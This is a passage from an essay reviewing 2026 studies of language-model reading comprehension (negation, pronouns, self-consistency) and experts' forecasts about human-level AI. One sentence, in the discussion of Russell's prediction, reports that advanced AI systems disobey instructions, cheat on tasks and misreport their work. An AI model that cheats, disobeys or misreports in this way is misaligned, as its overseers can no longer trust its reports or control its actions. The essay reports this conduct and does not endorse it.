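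Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a related test on ten models, up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A model produces something that should have a given property, and then the same model judges whether it does. The score corrects for lucky agreement:

(C − p) / (1 − p)

C is the share of cases in which the two steps agree, and p is the share expected by chance. When the models gave a valid example of a concept, they nearly always recognized it later, scoring 0.89 on average. They did much worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this and GPT-5.1 scored 0.20. With a standard error of 0.16, both scores are consistent with guessing. *PotARCin* (2026) found something similar with puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from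 a few coloured grids. Five models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

Marcus and Davis had identified the word "not" as surprisingly hard for deep learning, and studies from 2023 onward supported them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study by Truong and colleagues in which GPT-3 and similar models often ignored negation, and larger models ignored it more unless they had been trained to follow instructions. It also describes a 2026 audit of ethical questions, in which open models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. In its own tests, accuracy changed drastically when the same negation appeared as a prefix instead of the word "not".

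In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a large set of paired questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city is a correct answer to the second. They counted only pairs where the model answered the ordinary question correctly, and checked whether its answer changed for the negated one.

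| Model | Gave the same answer to the negated question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The more confident a model was in the answer "Madrid", the more often it repeated the word. One would expect the opposite from a reader who uses the answer to decide what to leave out.

Yoon and colleagues then examined the internals of several open models. Negation weakened the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, strengthened those that signal what kind of answer is wanted, and raised the probability of a default alternative such as "Paris". In Gemma 3 12B, negation reduced the share of one head's attention on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model handled it correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when the model failed. Models also failed more often when their default alternative was the answer that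 the negation ruled out.

These models suppressed the forbidden answer, sometimes not enough, rather than making a list and removing items from it as Marcus and Davis had recommended. The mechanism fits Marcus and Davis's diagnosis well, but the remedy did not require building in a list operation. Yoon and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B extra training that pushed it harder away from answers it was more confident in. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the set of questions used for training, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

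The question is also odd, and a person who read it on a quiz sheet might suspect a misprint and write "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues rely on psychologists' accounts of how people process negation, but human scores on the same questions would better show how strange the models' answers are. A request for a restaurant that isn't a McDonald's has an obvious purpose, so models may handle it better.

### Pronouns with and without an answer

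Results on pronouns favour the models more. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, collected 174 Reddit comments containing "they", "them" or a related form. The task was to decide whether the word refers to several people, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. In one comment, somebody complains that "them" posts online but doesn't answer email, and only an earlier comment in the thread shows that "them" is a single artist.

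The 73 people, who were students and paid online workers, each sorted 48 comments into three categories after reading a 250-word explanation of them. The models got the same explanation in their prompts. GPT-3 had disappointed Hartmann on this task in 2022, but Kimi K3, the best of more than 40 model set-ups in the newer test, got 94.5% right. A majority vote of the people got 86.2%, and the better half of them averaged 78.5%. Only the best person, at 95.7%, did better than Kimi K3. However, Hartmann wrote both the categories and the answer key, and some of the people's apparent errors exposed inconsistencies in the categories.

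Hartmann left out comments in which nobody could tell what "they" meant. *Correct-Detect* (2025), by Shore and colleagues, tested that kind of case. In an invented example, "Elsie phoned her aunt while she was at work", either woman might have been at work. The researchers measured how often models chose the same person as human readers when the sentence was clear, and how often models declined to choose when it wasn't. According to Hartmann, models could do either one well but not both. They could spot ambiguity when a prompt asked about it, but when asked to find the person, they picked one even when the sentence was ambiguous. People shifted between the two tasks without being told to.

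### The wallet again

None of these studies tested a new model on Marcus and Davis's wallet story. Using their printed questions would prove little now, since the book explains the answers. The closest results are the ones described earlier. Llama 3 kept track of what each character believed in short formulaic stories, and the best models of 2026 answered nearly all of a set of questions about a chapter of fiction they had just been given. Both results go against the prediction that deep learning systems can't answer questions whose answers a story only implies, but neither test changed one fact and checked whether the answer changed.

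The counterfactual claim has already partly failed, because anyone can now ask a chatbot about the bulge in Mr. Thompson's pocket and get an answer. A test would have to measure how often the answers are sensible for unfamiliar stories.

Rebooting AI also has cases that would make better tests than the wallet example, because new versions are easy to write. In one, a newspaper mentions that today would have been Ella Fitzgerald's hundredth birthday and that a saxophonist played alongside her in 1990. The questions are whether she was alive in 1960 and whether she was alive in 1860. A tester could invent a singer, change the dates and ask again.

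### People slip too, and models improve

Defenders of the models have three replies to these results, and the evidence for them varies.

People make many of the same mistakes. Only 51 of Dentella and colleagues' 400 participants got everything right, although the questions were meant to be trivial. Some early models also accepted the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which makes no sense, but linguists know it because people tend to accept it at first. Mahowald and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-2 seemed bad at matching verbs with subjects. Other researchers then found that its errors fell on sentences that people also found hard. This defense of the models is weakest for the questions about deceiving and hugging, where people did far better than most models.

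The second reply is that researchers often tested models that are now old. This is a strong reply to Dentella and colleagues, whose best model was already far ahead of the other six. Hartmann's results went from a failure to near the top of the human range in about four years. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026, still often named Madrid.

Reasoning before answering is the third. Dentella and colleagues excuse people's first reactions because people can get a sentence right on reflection, so it seems fair to give models the same chance. DeepSeek-R1 allows a fairly clean comparison, because DeepSeek built it from the same base model as V3 and trained it to reason at length. In Mancoridis and colleagues' tests, where lower is better:

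| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself about its own examples | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Misjudging examples after a correct definition | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Failing to produce a valid example | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Failing to edit an example correctly | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Disagreeing with its own answers to related questions | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Reasoning removed most of the contradictions in the first row, and OpenAI's o3-mini did even better, with 0.03 against GPT-4o's 0.64. Results in the other rows are mixed. The reasoning models of 2025 were early ones, so the same table for a 2026 model might look quite different.

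### Errors that would settle it

Mancoridis and colleagues can accept all three replies and still maintain that the kind of error matters more than the number. If a model's mistakes don't follow human patterns, a high score on a human exam doesn't justify the usual conclusions about what else the model can do. This seems right, and it is a practical warning for anyone who would let a model practise medicine because it passed a medical exam. It doesn't follow that the model understands nothing. A process different from the human one could still be good, and premise 4 holds only if that process leaves some important task undone.

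Two readings of the errors are possible. A model may understand ordinary language and sometimes slip, or it may rely on patterns that usually give the answer an understanding reader would give. They predict different things:

| What to check | Understands, but slips | Relies on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One concept in several tasks | Mistakes agree with each other, like the 5-8-5 haikus | The model contradicts itself from one task to the next |
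| What makes a question hard | More people, events or steps to keep track of | Unusual wording, or a strongly expected wrong answer |
| Time to reason | Most errors disappear | Errors remain, or move elsewhere |
| Training on one kind of error | New cases improve as well | Mostly the trained cases improve |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the models rely on patterns or understand and sometimes slip. The negation errors look like reliance on patterns, since a strongly expected answer made them more likely. But training against them carried over to other sets of questions, as one would expect if the models understand. Self-consistency is also hard to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models on a set of medical cases with mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and the more self-consistent models reproduced more of those mistakes. By the haiku argument, consistent misconceptions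 are typical of humans.

A match with human errors would also be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because models learn from text that people wrote, mistakes included. The most informative experiment would therefore give models and people the same new stories, in versions that differ by one fact, and compare their answers question by question. Both would work under the same conditions, answering once immediately and once with time to think. If a 2026 model failed where careful people fail, and did as well on the changed versions as on the originals, there would be little reason left to attribute its errors to pattern matching. If it did as well as people on average but did worse on versions that no person finds harder, the sceptics would have their best evidence yet.

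## Whether reading was the gate: forecasts and lists after 2020

In 2018 Russell told Ford that once an AGI (artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI) got past kindergarten reading level, it would "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". Language models passed that level years ago. In 2020 GPT-3 answered questions about a conversation nearly as well as people did, and the best models of 2026 can answer almost any question about a chapter they have just read.

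Russell also expected a machine that could read to know far more than any human, and that came true quickly. The rest of his prediction has come true only in part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems could finish AI research tasks that take experts hours or days by 2026, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But such systems also disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete.

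Russell's prediction also assumed a system that was already generally intelligent and then learned to read. People instead built a system that learned to read first and became more general afterwards, so nobody has tested the prediction as he worded it. He described the actual outcome better elsewhere in the interview, when he said there would be no single finishing line and that early AGIs would be "very spiky in different directions".

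### What Russell did with his list

In *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, an Aventine podcast episode from about 2021, Russell still estimated that half a dozen breakthroughs, or perhaps ten, were missing. He granted that better algorithms and faster machines had driven each other forward, but added that "the faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer".

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, still listed language among the areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs, along with long-range planning and cumulative learning. He wrote that current systems process thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, yet their understanding is "brittle and often parrot-like".

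In the same essay he also repeats his more generous forecast of 2020, that language might progress in this decade as vision had in the last. Search engines would then answer questions by reading and, "in a shallow sense", understanding nearly everything people have written. He expected this to produce good personal assistants and tutoring systems. He was now distinguishing shallow reading, which might arrive within the decade, from real reading, which still needed an idea. This distinction is easier to defend than what he had told Ford, but it leaves open how anyone would tell when shallow reading had become real.

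Russell thought the field would probably swing away within ten years from *end-to-end* deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task from data. It would return to systems built from separate parts with well-defined meanings, based on logic and probability, and use deep learning mainly to connect them to raw data. He said many colleagues disagreed. Four years later, the leading language models are still large networks trained on text. They use search engines, calculators and programming tools, which is a small step toward the systems he predicted, though the network controls when to use them.

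In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which included Russell, published a survey of 475 researchers. 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Russell told *New Scientist* that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him, and that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had visibly levelled off about a year earlier.

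Models have improved a great deal since then, partly because developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The dispute over whether the transformer was a new idea or more scaling applies to this training too. Either way, the training bears on planning over long periods, which Russell had ranked first. In three years, models went from tasks of seconds to tasks of days. That is a lot of progress, and it came without a theory of how to build a hierarchy of abstract actions, which Russell had expected to be necessary.

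### Marcus and Davis, Mitchell, Etzioni

In 2022, Marcus, Davis and their co-authors accepted that machines had beaten the Winograd schemas, but Marcus and Davis did not accept that machines had the ability the schemas were meant to measure. That March, Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks would still need to be combined with symbols, the explicit variables and rules of classical AI.

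Two months later he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by 2029, and listed five things he thought machines would still be unable to do. One was reading a novel and reliably answering questions about its plot, characters and motives that go beyond the literal text. The others were following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

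In late 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list also includes new novels and films, along with biographies without invented facts, legal briefs without invented cases, and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Critics could call this moving the goalposts, since the example was a page about a wallet in 2019 and a whole novel by 2022. Marcus can fairly answer that he had already proposed in 2014 that a program should watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. But reading has become a smaller part of his case. Rebooting AI devoted a whole chapter to it, while Marcus could lose the 2024 bet even if the machine failed on novels.

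In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Mitchell and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths, and that researchers need a science that can distinguish these kinds. This was a change from 2018, when Mitchell wrote of a single barrier that machines had failed to cross.

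In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" When they reordered the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. The models were from 2020 to 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but the same test can be given to any model.

Etzioni never listed language understanding as a separate item among his "canaries", the warning signs that human-level AI was near. He did list a machine that formulates its own learning problems, and an automated pipeline that proposes machine-learning research and runs the experiments comes close to that. Such a pipeline arrived well before the AI doctor, another of his canaries, so the order in which the canaries were met would not have been much of a guide to how near human-level AI was.

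### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, but they disagree on most points in this dispute. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That October he told *60 Minutes* that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word well, and that it is crazy to call such a system unintelligent on the grounds that it only predicts.

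This rests on Hinton's theory of understanding, in which a word is a bundle of learned features. The features of neighbouring words adjust each other until they fit together, like building blocks that can change their shape. A system that has found a good fit for all the words has understood the sentence, and Hinton thinks people do much the same. The theory recognizably describes attention. If it is right, premise 4 was wrong, because the theory needs no ideas that neural network researchers did not already have.

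The words "has to" are the weak point in Hinton's argument, as they were in Sutskever's argument about the detective novel, because real models can get much of their accuracy from simpler patterns. Hinton's best support is therefore the evidence from inside the networks, where editing a stored concept changed the answer.

Hinton thinks language models already understand what they read, but he expects human-level AI to require something more. In May 2023 he estimated, without much confidence, that AI would become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50.

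LeCun thinks the field is taking the wrong approach. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build world models that learn from video and other sensor data. In April 2026 he told an audience that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

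Accounts differ on how firmly Yann LeCun rules out language models. In June he spoke with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he granted the models are superhuman at translation but said "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), which covers the same conversation, reports that he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". By September he was calling them "not a viable path".

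His main argument is a piece of arithmetic, which the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out:

1. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, about all the text on the public internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, or roughly 100.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
3. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

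A small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from everything people have written. LeCun concludes that text can never be enough for human-level AI.

Counting bytes is a poor way to compare the two, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while a page of text condenses what somebody observed and thought. Thorbecke notes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that people often cite Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best route to intelligence. She lost her sight and hearing before she was two and still became a well-known writer, so most of those terabytes can't have been necessary. But she could touch and move things, which is closer to LeCun's world models than to reading web pages.

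LeCun's second argument is about the method of prediction. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. In a February speech in India, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that generating predictions therefore works for text and fails for continuous, noisy data. This explains why his company doesn't train its systems to predict every pixel, but it doesn't show that intellectual work requires video.

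In the same speech LeCun claimed that language models can't predict the consequences of actions, and that agents can't exist without this ability. Of his claims, this one fits the evidence of 2026 worst. An agent that works for hours on a research task has to anticipate what its changes to a program will do, or at least run the program and learn from the result. LeCun would reply that code, mathematics and law are the fields where "language supports reasoning", and that no robot can yet do what a cat can. He and the makers of language models may be aiming at different things. A machine that did all of people's intellectual work but couldn't load a dishwasher would be human-level by a common definition, though not by his.

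Like LeCun, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and oversees its Gemini models, has doubts about current systems. At Davos in January 2026 he called them "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Brown, a physicist at DeepMind, defended their design in a debate with LeCun (The Decoder).

### What researchers forecast

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers nearly the same questions four times. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when every occupation could be fully automated. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

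| Survey taken | Researchers | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These dates are not the answers of a typical researcher. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve Fᵢ to each person's answers and averages the curves:

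F(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The date in the table is the year F reaches 0.5. It depends on the choice of curve and the way of averaging.

The wording of the question affects the forecast date more. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the last column should never show a later date than the one before it. In the 2024 round, its date is 56 years later, and AI Impacts can't fully explain why. The changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the questions stayed nearly the same.

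The forecast date for AI doing every task changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 12 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. By Russell's arithmetic, removing language from the list would bring the date only about five years closer. A 12-year shift suggests that researchers changed their minds about more than one item, or about how hard such items are. But they still put the date 24 years away, so the shift was much smaller than one would expect if they had seen language as the last obstacle.

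Forecasts for single language tasks were early in some cases and late in others. In 2016 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of matching people at translating languages by 2024, writing a high-school essay by 2026 and writing a best-selling book by 2049. The translation forecast was about right or slightly late, given that LeCun, a sceptic, now calls the models superhuman at it. Machines reached the essay milestone early, as GPT-4 got the top mark in 2023 on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

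In the 2023 survey round, AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 a system could build a payment-processing site from scratch, or download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further) without help, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Systems that now do research tasks lasting hours or days can very probably download and fine-tune a model without help.

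Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had himself argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, though he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

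Many researchers still share the general form of premise 4, that some new idea is necessary. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% said that current methods are enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years, so a fair number of people apparently think the breakthrough is close. The sample is small, and respondents weren't asked what the breakthrough would be about.

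### Three explanations

Machines have been able to read well enough to be useful for several years, but human-level AI has not followed, at least on the stricter definitions. This doesn't count against premise 3, which sets no limit on how long it could take to follow.

One explanation is that reading was necessary but not sufficient, as Russell's list implied. The models' remaining weaknesses fit this explanation fairly well. They don't accumulate knowledge from one job to the next as an employee does, and they still lose track of what they are doing in long projects. The pace of progress fits it less well. Russell expected each item on the list to need its own unpredictable new idea, but planning and reasoning have improved together with reading.

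A second explanation is that machines have only partly learned to read. They still make mistakes with the word "not", and they learn much less from one pass through a new book than a person does, though learning from books was supposed to let them surpass everyone. If this is the main reason, failures on big tasks should often come from misreading. In the Todai Robot project, the robot's mathematics scores rose sharply when people helped it only with the wording. Researchers could run a similar test on GPT-6's failed debugging tasks by rewriting each one in short, unambiguous sentences with the relevant code already marked, then checking whether the model succeeds, which would mean reading was the limit, or still fails for some other reason.

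The 2026 results on long fiction are already evidence against the second explanation. The best models could read the right chapter when given it, but they lacked a good way to find it.

The third explanation is that reading was never a prerequisite for human-level AI. In LeCun's version, intelligence depends on knowing how the physical world behaves, which cats and babies learn without text. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't explain why training on text made models so capable at programming and mathematics.

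A milder version fits better. Reading may have been one of several abilities, along with programming and reasoning, that improved because large networks were trained to predict text, and none had to wait for the others. On this view Russell, Marcus and Davis were right that a human-level machine must be able to read, but mistaken in treating reading as a separate problem with its own solution. The other abilities on their lists would also be easier to forecast than they thought, at least as long as this training keeps producing improvements. Physical skill and learning on the job are the hardest cases for this view, because the text that models train on contains little of either.
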